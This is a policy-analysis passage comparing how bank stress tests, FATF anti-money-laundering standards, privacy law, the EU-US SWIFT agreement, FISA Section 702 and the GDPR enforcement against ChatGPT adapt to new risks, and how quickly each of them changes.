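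How much this contributed is disputed. The Fed was reviewing its own conduct, and Michael Barr, the vice chair who led the review, favoured stronger rules. The Fed admits in its report that the effect of the policy changes is difficult to judge. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners did not need tougher rules or more powers, and should use the considerable tools they had to address the risks that could cause a bank to fail. Kupiec similarly complained that the examiners' letters to SVB never dealt with its actual financial risks. He overstates this, since the November 2022 finding did concern interest rates, but the Fed's review confirms that in early 2023 supervisors were still criticising how SVB managed its liquidity without addressing its actual liquidity position.

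### Adding scenarios

The Fed can add a new scenario to its stress tests without asking banks to ratify it. For the 2023 test it added an "exploratory market shock", a milder recession with higher inflation and sharply rising short-term rates. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies release hypothetical scenarios for 2023 bank stress tests* (2023) dates the announcement to 9 February, a month before SVB failed, so the addition was not a response to that failure.

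The exploratory shock covered only the trading books of the largest American banks and did not affect their capital requirements. In June the Federal Reserve (2023) reported that those trading books could withstand the rise in rates. The result was little help in judging a bank like SVB, whose trouble came from the ordinary bonds it had bought with customers' deposits. In that month's results, the Fed also called for "humility" about judging the strength of large banks and said that tests should cover more kinds of risk.

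The 2024 exercise came closer to covering the gap. According to the Fed's announcement, reprinted in Ohio Society of CPAs' *Federal Reserve Board releases the hypothetical scenarios for its annual stress test* (2024), it included a recession with persistent inflation and rising interest rates, and two market shocks in which five large hedge funds failed. The Fed ran it separately from the main stress test and planned to publish only totals for the banking system. Because no bank's requirements depended on the results, it was easier to add questions quickly, but a bank that did badly faced no automatic consequence.

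Supervisors also changed how they used their existing powers. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes how, in 2023, they began continuously monitoring a small number of firms that were vulnerable to a loss of funding, including by checking how those firms managed interest-rate risk. This addressed the cause of SVB's failure more directly than a new stress-test scenario did.

### Confining examiners to material financial risk

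In 2025 American regulators began to narrow what examiners could formally criticise. In October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervise banks alongside the Fed, proposed a rule limiting when an examiner could issue a matter requiring attention. An examiner could do so only if the bank had broken a banking law, or if a practice departed from accepted standards of prudent banking and had caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material harm to the bank's finances. Examiners could still make suggestions about lesser problems, but the bank would not have to act on them. In November the Fed published similar instructions to its own examiners, telling them to give priority to material financial risks over procedures and paperwork.

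The agencies also began removing "reputation risk", the chance that bad publicity will cost a bank customers or money, from bank supervision. The OCC told its examiners to stop considering it in March 2025, and the Fed followed in June. In October the OCC and the FDIC proposed to write the change into their rules, and to forbid officials from pressing banks to close accounts because of a customer's political or religious views or lawful but unpopular business activities. Supporters argued that examiners had used this hard-to-measure risk to push banks into dropping customers such as cryptocurrency firms and gun sellers.

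SVB is the best example for supporters of the wider change. Examiners gave it three times as many findings as similar banks, but only one, issued four months before the failure, concerned the models that were hiding its losses from rising rates. Examiners with fewer procedural faults to write up might have got to the interest-rate risk sooner.

Barr, by then an ordinary member of the Fed's Board, warned in November 2025 that weaker supervision would make it harder for examiners to act before it was too late. The record at SVB gives his argument some support. In August 2022 supervisors agreed that the bank's safety did not appear to be under threat, because its finances still looked satisfactory. They had already issued findings that its board and risk managers were not doing their jobs. A bank able to demand proof of likely financial harm could have contested those findings, even though they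 described the weakness that let the losses grow.

Much would depend on which future conditions an examiner may treat as foreseeable. In the worked example, a rise of 1.33 points wipes out the bank's capital, which is clearly material harm. But an examiner who warned of a 4-point rise at the start of 2022 would have contradicted the Fed's scenarios. The severe scenario kept short-term rates near zero, and the baseline took them to only 1.5 per cent by 2024. If examiners must justify a finding by its likely financial effect, the official forecast may limit the open question as well as the closed one.

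The case against reputation risk is stronger. Examiners do not need the term to criticise a bank that depends on large, uninsured deposits from one industry, because they can call that a liquidity risk. Depositors ran on SVB because they lost confidence in it, but a formal finding about its reputation would have added nothing to the six liquidity findings the bank received in November 2021.

### Letting banks comment on the test

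In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) also proposed to publish the models behind its stress test results and invite public comment on them, to make the test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing requirements until 2027, when it could recalculate them with models that reflected the comments.

The banks' results in the 2026 test therefore would not change their capital requirements. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that their combined capital fell by less in that test than in any other since the Fed reformed the system in 2020.

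On 30 September 2026 the Fed's Board voted 6–1 to make the changes final. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will seek comment on both scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. Averaging protects a bank from a sudden jump in its capital requirement, but it also delays the effect of a newly discovered risk. If a bank's capital falls by 2 points in one year's test and by 4 points in the next because the Fed has added a risk it had missed, the average is 3 points, so the bank must prepare for only half of the increase in the first year.

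Yearly comment gives people outside the Fed a regular chance to point out a missing scenario, and they had no such chance before the 2022 test. It also lets the banks argue against a scenario that would raise their capital requirements, and they have the most money at stake and the most staff to write comments. The Board still makes the final decision.

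## Money-laundering standards that grow without a treaty

The Federal Reserve can add a scenario to its stress test by a Board vote, but it has authority only over American banks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments with a small secretariat in Paris, has no legal authority over any bank. But since 1990 it has repeatedly expanded what banks in some 200 countries and territories ask their customers, without needing a treaty.

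FATF publishes 40 recommendations on how countries should stop criminals from disguising the origin of their money. In a history of its first 20 years, FATF (2010) concedes that they are "not binding instruments under international law", but adds that pressure to follow them has grown. The pressure comes from governments reviewing one another and from public lists of countries with weak controls.

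### Reviews and lists

Experts from other countries review a country's laws and, under a method FATF adopted in 2013, judge whether the laws work. France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered for the first reviews in 1991. Nine regional bodies now use the same method, which extends the system to 205 countries and territories, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force 30 Years* (2019).

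A country with poor grades can end up on a public list. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed dates. For those on the "black list", currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, FATF asks governments to make their banks check transactions more closely. It also asks governments to end relationships with North Korean banks and restrict those with Iranian banks.

FATF does not call for extra checks on a country just because it is on the grey list. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, reports that banks should take the findings into account but not cut off whole classes of customers. Yet FATF relies on banks reacting strongly. Its history explains that a listed country's trading partners may face higher costs or stop doing business there, which pushes the government to reform. By February 2019 FATF had publicly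 identified 69 countries, and 44 of them had made the reforms and left the process. Israel and Russia were on the first list in 2000 and later became members, although FATF suspended Russia in February 2023.

FATF wants banks to be cautious enough about a listed country to worry its government, but not so cautious that they abandon ordinary customers there. It has no direct control over how cautious a bank becomes.

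### From a meeting in Paris to a question at the bank

Recommendation 16, often called the travel rule, sets out the information that must travel with a payment. FATF's members revised it in June 2025, after two public consultations that drew more than 300 responses. According to FATF (2025), messages for cross-border payments of more than $1,000 or €1,000 between individuals will have to include a name, address and date of birth.

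Each country must now write the change into its own laws or banking rules, and its supervisors must check that banks follow them. If a customer wants to send money abroad and the bank has no verified address for them, it will have to ask for one. In October 2025 FATF published the method its assessors will use to grade countries on the new rule. A parliament can still refuse to adopt the rule, but the country will get a lower grade, and FATF can list a country that gets enough low grades.

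Governments have until the end of 2030 to implement FATF's revised Travel Rule. That is unusually long, because FATF's changes normally take effect at once, according to *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule*, a commentary by CGAP, an organisation that promotes financial services for poor people.

Changes to the lists reach customers much sooner. FATF updated its lists on 19 June 2026, and four days later the Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Countries and territories in AML/CFT/CPF Handbook appendices updated* (2026) told firms to immediately treat the newly listed countries as non-compliant. Firms also had to review their existing customer relationships. A customer in Jersey with business in Iraq, which had just joined the grey list, could expect new questions that summer.

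### What FATF has added since 1990

The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, set up FATF in 1989 to deal with drug money. Its remit has widened many times since, and the main additions changed what banks had to find out.

| Date | Addition | What banks had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Laundering of drug money | Who the customer is |
| 1996 | Proceeds of other serious crimes | Whether a transaction looks suspicious enough to report, whatever the crime |
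| October 2001 | Terrorist finance | Where money is going, as well as where it came from |
| February 2012 | Finance for weapons of mass destruction | Whether UN sanctions over such weapons apply to a customer |
| October 2018 and June 2019 | Crypto-assets | Who is sending and receiving them |
| June 2025 | Fraud, as an explicit aim of the travel rule | Whether a payment is going to the intended person |

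*White paper on crime 2010* (2010), from Japan's Ministry of Justice, notes that FATF extended the range of crimes again in 2003. The 2001 extension to terrorist financing had also changed what banks needed to check. Money laundering starts with the proceeds of a crime, but a terrorist can buy explosives with a legally earned salary, so banks could no longer ask only where money came from.

### Terrorist finance: 49 days to write the rules

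On 6 October 2001, G7 finance ministers welcomed a plan for a special FATF meeting. At the meeting, the US Treasury secretary asked the members to adopt special recommendations on terrorist finance. They agreed on eight on 30 October, 49 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Around the same time, the American government also began obtaining records of international bank transfers, which later caused a dispute over privacy.

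The members could move this fast partly because some of them already had such rules. HM Treasury (2001) expected the agreement to give all members regulation as comprehensive as Britain's. By contrast, FATF held two rounds of public consultation between October 2010 and September 2011 before it adopted its general revision in 2012.

FATF members promised to comply with the eight recommendations by June 2002. They finished the first phase of assessing themselves in February, according to the OECD's *FATF Acts Against Terrorist Financing, Money Laundering and Non-cooperative Jurisdictions* (2002). Elsewhere the rules, which FATF had written in seven weeks, took much longer to become law. In 2015, 14 years after writing them, FATF examined whether nearly 200 jurisdictions had properly made terrorist financing a crime and could freeze terrorists' assets. Afterwards 96 countries, about half of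 those examined, passed new laws to fix the gaps it had found in their basic legislation.

### Crypto-assets: five years to write the rules

FATF published a report on the risks of virtual currencies in June 2014, when Bitcoin was five years old. It then issued guidance on the exchanges where people swap such currencies for ordinary money. In October 2018 it amended Recommendation 15 to cover crypto-assets. In June 2019, five years after the first report, it added a detailed note explaining how the rules applied to them.

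FATF also replaced "virtual currency" with a broader term, "virtual asset", meaning a digital representation of value that people can trade or transfer and use for payment or investment. The definition is based on what an asset does, so it covers tokens that did not exist in 2018. The travel rule also applies, so a crypto exchange must pass on details of the sender and recipient, as a bank does with a wire transfer.

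FATF's seventh update on how countries apply these rules (FATF, 2026) covers the 149 jurisdictions assessed by April 2026. One was compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 not compliant. The share that was compliant or largely compliant was 35 per cent, up from 23 per cent of the 53 jurisdictions assessed by 2022.

Putting the rules into practice has taken longer still. In a 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions said they had passed a travel rule for crypto firms. Of those 91, 55 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action on it, which is 60 per cent, not "almost half" as the summary of the update says. Only 36 had acted, seven years after the detailed rule. The survey overstates overall progress, because 58 of the 205 jurisdictions did not reply and FATF did not put these questions to countries that had yet to decide whether to allow crypto firms.

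The rules also depend on there being a firm that regulators can question. People who keep crypto-assets in their own digital wallets can pay each other directly, without a bank or exchange seeing their names. Of the 66 jurisdictions that gave such transfers a risk rating, 58 rated them high. FATF's standards do not cover trading systems that nobody controls, because there is no one to regulate.

Criminals have adapted to the firms that do cooperate. After the issuer of a dollar-linked token froze more than $29 million belonging to a Cambodian financial group, the group launched its own token and marketed it as impossible to freeze. Authorities have linked the group to at least $4 billion of illicit money, some of it stolen by North Korean hackers.

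### Charities and Recommendation 8

The eighth of the October 2001 recommendations, reprinted in International Information Programs' *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (2001), described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and called on countries to ensure that terrorists could not misuse them. The worry had a basis, since Al-Qaeda had raised substantial funds through charities. But the recommendation did not distinguish high-risk charities from low-risk ones, such as a village school fund.

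*FATF's Recommendation 8*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that some banks then dropped charities in large numbers. Some governments imposed burdensome licensing and intrusive audits on all charities, or made them report suspicious transactions as banks do. According to the commentary, charities took almost ten years to work out where their problems came from.

FATF narrowed its recommendation on charities in 2016 to make clear that most were not high-risk. In 2022 Nicaragua nevertheless used a new anti-money-laundering law to shut down groups working on human rights and democracy, while claiming to comply with FATF's standards.

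FATF made a second correction in November 2023, acknowledging that countries had applied disproportionate measures that stopped some charities from doing legitimate work (FATF, 2023). In the new text, FATF asks countries to identify which charities face a real risk and to take measures proportionate to that risk. FATF adds that governments need not require charities to check people's identities or file reports as banks do.

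FATF attributes the harm to countries misapplying its rules. The Charity and Security Network (2024) replied that better wording would not be enough, because the system still presumes that all governments mean well. Nicaragua's case supports that argument, since its law came six years after the first correction. According to *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society* (Global NPO Coalition on FATF, 2025), FATF responded in June 2025 by adding a way to raise unintended consequences while it follows up on a country's weaknesses, including during grey-listing. Charities had long asked for this, because much of the documented pressure on them comes at that stage.

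### Too many reports and too few customers

New questions also produce more suspicious-activity reports, which banks send to a national financial intelligence unit. Serious crime is rare among ordinary payments, so even a good filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank screens a million payments, of which 100 are criminal. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. A second filter for another equally rare crime would add about as many more.

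Bank staff can dismiss some of these alerts instead of reporting them, but they have little reason to be strict. A bank risks a large fine for missing a criminal and usually pays nothing for an unnecessary report. More reports help only if authorities can use them, and FATF found in the early 2000s that authorities in some countries lacked the capacity to use financial intelligence in investigations.

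It is often cheapest for a bank to refuse service to an entire group of customers that seems risky. FATF calls this "de-risking" and opposes it. Refugees and poor people are especially exposed because many lack the documents that banks ask for. Customers who lose their accounts may turn to unregulated services, where investigators can see less of what they do. Past a certain point, requiring banks to ask customers more questions can therefore reduce what the authorities know.

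In February 2025, FATF changed its standards to require countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower (FATF, 2025). Supervisors must also look out for banks that do more than the risk justifies.

### Who writes the rules, and how they defend them

Twenty-nine governments and two international organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council, wrote the 2001 recommendations. They called on "all countries in the world" to adopt the rules and planned to start, by June 2002, identifying countries that fell short. Today FATF has 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, which is suspended, while 205 jurisdictions face the reviews. The nine regional bodies attend meetings as associate members and can comment on drafts. In June 2026 FATF launched a group of its president and the heads of the regional bodies, but the group can only advise.

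FATF defends itself mainly by arguing that criminals look for the weakest country and the newest method. One badly supervised financial centre can undo its neighbours' work, and a standard that needed 205 ratifications would always be out of date. FATF officials also argue that each country can adapt the recommendations to its own law and concentrate on its own risks. As evidence of success, FATF cites Spain, which secured eight times as many money-laundering convictions in 2015 as in 2002.

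The argument about speed is persuasive. FATF had a rule on crypto-assets within five years of its first report, while the IAEA's Board has never used its quick procedure for updating the Additional Protocol's lists. The evidence of results is weaker. More convictions show that prosecutors are using the law, but not that criminals are laundering less money. By 2019 no country had earned the top grade for stopping criminals from hiding assets behind companies. FATF itself concluded that the problem was countries not using their laws effectively, which adding recommendations does not solve.

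### Whether the scope ever shrinks

The range of subjects FATF covers works like a ratchet, a rule or habit that lets scope move in only one direction. The log of amendments that FATF (2012) keeps with its current recommendations, together with the later changes, does not show it dropping any category of crime or type of business. For three decades FATF's mandate also expired unless renewed, but in April 2019 ministers made it open-ended.

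FATF has been more willing to ease its demands on countries. It narrowed the rules on charities in 2016 and 2023, removing some organisations from their scope altogether, and loosened checks on low-risk customers in 2025. In June 2026 it changed Recommendation 6 so that sanctions on terrorists do not block humanitarian aid (FATF, 2026).

The corrections also took far longer than the additions. FATF wrote the original rule on charities within 49 days of an attack and first corrected it almost 15 years later. The humanitarian exemption copied one that the UN Security Council had adopted three and a half years earlier, in December 2022. Governments feel the effects of an attack at once and fear blame for the next one, but the burden of needless questions falls on charities and customers, who have no vote in FATF and needed years to show where the harm came from.

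Ministers agreed in April 2026 to focus on fraud and on matching controls to risk, according to the *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (FATF, 2026). Two months later, FATF approved new work on the risks of casinos and online gambling.

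## Privacy law: narrow data requests and broad regulators

FATF decides what banks must find out about their customers, but European privacy law limits how anyone may use that information. An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not freely use it for another. In 2010 this rule shaped an agreement that lets the US Treasury search records of international bank transfers, but only for links to terrorism.

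European law also gives privacy regulators broad powers to investigate organisations that handle personal data. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the Italian regulator used these powers to stop the company from processing Italians' data through it. The regulator relied on a 2016 law, and the EU's AI Act was still a draft.

### Why a new use needs a new justification

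The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses incompatible with those purposes, a rule lawyers call purpose limitation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above ordinary legislation, also requires that personal data be processed for specified purposes.

An organisation may use personal data for a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, the GDPR tells organisations to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how they obtained the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people and what safeguards exist. A shop that holds customers' addresses for deliveries could probably use them to recall a faulty kettle, but it could not sell them to an insurer. An incompatible use may still go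 ahead if the person consents, or if a law authorises it and is necessary and proportionate.

In arms control, the parties can remove most limits on inspection if they all agree. In privacy law, purpose limitation protects people who take no part in the negotiations, so a court can forbid two governments from using data they already hold to answer a new question, even if both want to and the search would cost nothing.

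Privacy laws that require a specific purpose for keeping records make it hard to prepare for unforeseen dangers, since an official who wants to keep records in case some unknown risk appears cannot name such a purpose. Supporters see this restriction as the main benefit of the rule, because a government that can keep everything for later can eventually ask anything about anyone.

### Searching bank transfers for terrorists

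Banks send one another payment instructions through SWIFT, a company based in Belgium. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT's American data centre to hand over records for what it calls the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, which newspapers revealed in 2006. From the start of 2010, SWIFT kept messages sent within Europe on European servers, out of reach of the American orders, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to obtain them.

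The Council of the European Union (2009), which represents the member governments, approved a first version of the agreement that would apply provisionally from 1 February 2010. The Treaty of Lisbon had just given the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. On 11 February Parliament rejected this one by 378 votes to 196, largely because members thought it did too little to protect Europeans' data. The European Commission (2010) reported that no data was transferred under the first version and that the Treasury could not reach the records on SWIFT's European server.

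Both sides had reason to hurry because the Americans had lost access to the data. According to the *Council Decision of 28 June 2010*, the Council authorised new talks on 11 May and approved the signing of a second version 48 days later. Parliament accepted it in July, and it took effect on 1 August. The veto left the Treasury without access for six months, but it gained Parliament a European check on every request for data and a European overseer to watch the searches.

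The European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) works as follows:

1. The Treasury sends SWIFT a request for data and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency.
2. Europol checks that the request identifies the data as clearly as possible, shows why the Treasury needs them and is "tailored as narrowly as possible". The Treasury may not ask for payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary euro transfers.
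3. If Europol approves, SWIFT must supply the data. It sends them in bulk because it cannot pick out one person's messages.
4. The Treasury keeps the data apart from its other databases. An analyst may search them only with existing information that gives reason to believe the subject is linked to terrorism or its financing.
5. Independent overseers, including one the Commission appoints, review the searches and can block any that break the rules.
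6. The Treasury deletes data that nobody has extracted within five years. Agencies that receive a lead from the programme may use it only in terrorism cases.

The agreement also bans data mining and automated profiling. An analyst can start with a known suspect and discover an unknown accomplice, but cannot run software over all the payments to look for an unfamiliar pattern. The ban protects millions of people who have done nothing suspicious, but it also rules out the kind of search most likely to reveal a danger nobody anticipated.

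### What the reviews found

European and American officials regularly review the programme together. The European Commission's *Report on the second joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2012) covers statistics on the programme's use and Europol's checks, among other things. The reviewers have repeatedly concluded that the Treasury followed the safeguards.

Europol's own data-protection supervisors were less satisfied. In 2011 they reported that Europol had approved every one of the first requests, though they were too vague for it to test against the agreement's criteria. American officials had given some of the justification orally, which left the supervisors little to examine. Europol was also a poor choice to restrict the supply of data, because it benefits from them and so may have had a reason to approve the requests. The agreement lets Europol and national authorities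 ask the Treasury to run searches for them.

In October 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency had been accessing SWIFT's data by other means, Parliament called for the EU to suspend the agreement. The Commission consulted the US government, said it had found no breach and left the agreement in place. Parliament could veto a new agreement but could not suspend an existing one without a proposal from the Commission.

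The permitted purpose of the EU-US agreement on SWIFT data has not changed since 2010. EU Monitor summarises it as preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting terrorism or terrorist financing. Over the same period, FATF extended its standards to weapons finance and fraud. SWIFT's records could help investigators with both, but using them would require a new agreement and the European Parliament's consent. The current agreement renews automatically each year unless one side objects, so the parties can keep the old purpose without discussing a new one.

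### The EU Court and passengers to Canada

A court can also block a broad purpose that governments have already negotiated into an agreement. In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement on passenger name records, the booking information that airlines hold, such as contact details, travel companions, payments and baggage. Canada wanted to screen arriving passengers for links to terrorism and serious international crime. The European Parliament asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the agreement was lawful before voting on it.

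In July 2017, in Opinion 1/15, the Court answered that the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood. The judges accepted that Canada could screen passengers on arrival, even with automated methods, because fighting terrorism and serious crime justified it. They objected to provisions that went further:

- Canada could also have used the data to oversee its public administration and to comply with court orders, which the Court found too vague.
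- Some categories of data were open-ended, including a field for general remarks.
- Canada could have received sensitive data, such as information revealing religion or health, without a precise enough justification.
- Officials could have used the data during a passenger's stay without new grounds for suspicion or, except in emergencies, approval from a court or independent body.
- Canada could have kept everyone's data for five years, even after passengers had left the country without giving any cause for concern.

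Negotiators include open-ended categories, such as a general field or a residual purpose, because they cannot predict what officials will need when unforeseen risks arise. The Court treated that flexibility as a defect. The EU and Canada signed a replacement agreement in October 2024, more than seven years after the opinion.

### American surveillance under Section 702

American law gave officials far more freedom to collect foreign communications, but required them to get renewed approval from a court every year and from Congress every few years. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let intelligence agencies obtain emails, calls and other communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target, provided the targets were foreigners abroad.

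The attorney general and the director of national intelligence instead wrote certifications naming the kinds of intelligence the agencies could collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of 11 federal judges, reviewed these certifications, each covering up to a year, along with the rules for choosing targets, handling data and searching what the agencies had collected. It also reviewed how well the agencies had followed earlier rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) lists four subjects the court has approved: foreign governments, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drugs.

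The fourth subject shows how this system was extended to a new issue. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international production, distribution and financing of drugs driving overdose deaths. The government then asked the court to approve a certification covering these drugs. ODNI reports that the court refused on 20 February 2025 and approved an amended version seven weeks later, 354 days after the law changed. Only the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency may use the certification for their own intelligence work.

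Congress also widened the same law's definition of who must help with collection. In 2023 a higher surveillance court had rejected the government's argument that one company had to help. The *New York Times* identified the company as a data centre, according to the digital rights group EFF. Congress then extended the duty to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, called the law "one of the most dramatic and terrifying expansions of government surveillance authority in history". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) called the change a "technical modification", which is hard to accept because the government had lost in court under the old wording.

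### The expiry date and what followed

Section 702 also had a sunset clause, a date on which it would lapse unless Congress renewed it. *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that Congress has generally used renewals to amend the law. Some amendments have expanded surveillance and others have restricted it. The 2024 renewal extended the law to drugs, but it also permanently banned agencies from collecting messages that merely mentioned a target and barred the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from most searches aimed only at finding evidence of crime.

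FBI searches for Americans in data collected under Section 702 fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). ODNI called the 2025 increase slight, although it was about a third. Privacy advocates want officials to obtain a warrant before such searches, but that would not help people outside the United States, whose communications the programme was meant to collect.

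The 2024 renewal of Section 702 was due to end on 20 April 2026, but Congress first extended it by ten days. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up and both chambers settled for another short extension. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) attributes a collapse in Democratic support partly to President Trump's decision to put Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, briefly in charge of the intelligence agencies, so a dispute over an appointment contributed to the lapse.

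Collection continued, however. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court authorisations remain valid until they expire, and that companies must still comply. The court reportedly approved the latest certifications in March 2026, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. This removed much of the pressure on lawmakers to decide, and Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found them in no hurry a month after the lapse.

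In November the intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore the law, and some senators hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the law, wanted to act before the newly elected Congress met because otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). By 18 November negotiators had not settled whether to include it in the defence bill.

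If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 agencies had about 606 targets under such orders, compared with 349,823 under Section 702, so they could not simply move the whole programme to individual orders. In June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order filling the gap. A lapse could therefore move some surveillance out of the court's view. After September 2001 the Bush administration collected communications outside the Act because it found the procedures too burdensome, and that collection did not become public until 2005.

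### Regulators who work from principles

Every EU country has at least one independent data-protection authority to enforce the GDPR, which covers any information about an identifiable person, whatever the technology. Its general principles require an organisation to have a legal basis for using the data, tell people what it is doing, keep the data accurate and collect no more than it needs.

A privacy regulator can order a company to provide any information it needs, examine all the personal data involved and enter the company's premises, subject to national procedural law. It can restrict or ban the processing and fine the company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also decide which records matter after the investigation has begun, whereas an inspector under the INF Treaty had to let a small lorry leave the factory unopened.

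OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited a recent data breach, inaccurate answers about people, and the lack of age checks and of a clear legal basis for training the model on huge amounts of personal data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The Garante set out what the company had to change, and the service returned on 28 April with a fuller explanation of how OpenAI used data, a way for Europeans to object to their data being used in training, and an age check.

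The emergency order changed the product within a month, but the final decision came only in December 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, almost three years after the emergency order. OpenAI had by then established its European base in Ireland, and the Garante passed its file to the Irish authority, which is the lead regulator for the company's later conduct.

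Other authorities had similar questions about AI models, and different national answers would have left companies unsure what to do. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, for a common view. The Board answered in December with Opinion 28/2024.

The Board said that authorities could not assume a model trained on personal data was anonymous. The developer would have to show that the chance of anyone extracting a person's data from the model, deliberately or by accident, was insignificant. Companies could rely on their "legitimate interest" in developing a model only if they identified a lawful interest, showed that they needed the data to pursue it, and showed that people's rights did not outweigh it. Training a model unlawfully could also make its later use unlawful, unless the model was anonymous. The Board based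 these conclusions on existing law and left national authorities to judge particular models.

The authorities' powers are still limited to matters involving personal data. In the earlier example of a laboratory whose modest training run produced a dangerous model, a privacy regulator could ask where the laboratory got the personal data in its training set, but would have a much weaker basis for asking whether the model could help design a weapon. Privacy regulators acted on chatbots early largely because developers had collected so much text about people.

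### Changing the principles themselves

General principles need fewer amendments than lists, but amending them can be very slow. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened Convention 108 for signature in 1981. It was the first binding international treaty on data protection and now has 55 parties. The Council opened an amending protocol for signature in October 2018. The protocol adds duties to report data breaches, rights for people subject to automated decisions and stronger powers for regulators.

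The protocol could take effect once every party had ratified it. After five years, it could also take effect among the parties that had accepted it, if there were at least 38. In late 2025, seven years after it opened for signature, it still had too few ratifications. The old Convention stayed in force, and the EU's members already had the GDPR, so the delay mattered most in countries with weaker laws.

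The EU can change the GDPR by ordinary legislation, without each country having to ratify the change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The amendments would confirm that developing and operating an AI system can count as a legitimate interest, and would treat information as personal only for organisations that could reasonably identify the person. They would also make it easier to reuse data for scientific research without testing whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

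The Commission argues that clearer rules would help European companies and reduce paperwork. In February 2026 the Board and the EU's data-protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data, which they said would significantly narrow the law's protection. Narrowing the definition would also reduce what regulators can oversee, because their powers depend on it. A company that held coded records and could not identify anyone in them might no longer have to answer a regulator's questions about them. Parliament and the Council must both approve the changes.

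### Rights, speed and predictability

The bank-transfer agreement protects people before a search happens, since a German whose payment records are in the Treasury's database should never be the subject of a search unless someone already has reason to suspect a link to terrorism. A privacy regulator usually acts after a company has used the data, which was too late for Italians whose words OpenAI had already used for training. But the regulator's broad powers apply mainly to companies rather than to the people in the records, so the objection to open-ended searches of private lives applies much less to those powers. Companies also have rights, and the Rome court's decision shows why appeals matter when a regulator works from general principles.

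Broad principles allowed a much faster response. The Garante acted 120 days after ChatGPT appeared, whereas American agencies waited almost a year for permission to add drugs, and no new subject has been added to the bank-transfer agreement in 16 years. This comparison uses the Garante's emergency order, because its final decision took 21 months and was not upheld. The quick action also left users without the service for four weeks while the company and the regulator worked out what the law required.

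The agreement is more predictable than the GDPR. The Treasury, SWIFT and European governments can read in advance what a search may be for. A company training a chatbot in 2022 could not have learned from the GDPR whether collecting text from the public web was lawful, and even from the Board's 2024 opinion it can learn only which arguments a regulator will consider. Section 702 is less predictable than the agreement but more predictable than the GDPR. Its subjects came from approved certifications, but the government kept the certifications and court orders secret at first, and ODNI (2025) published the opinions on drugs only in August 2025, four months after the court approved the new subject.

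Much of the difference comes from who can refuse the terms. The United States and the EU each needed the other's consent, so they agreed on a fixed purpose for the data, and the EU's institutions could reject anything broader. OpenAI had no vote on the GDPR. It could leave Italy, and did for four weeks, but it returned on the regulator's terms because it wanted the customers.

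## The AI rules now in force and the risks they name

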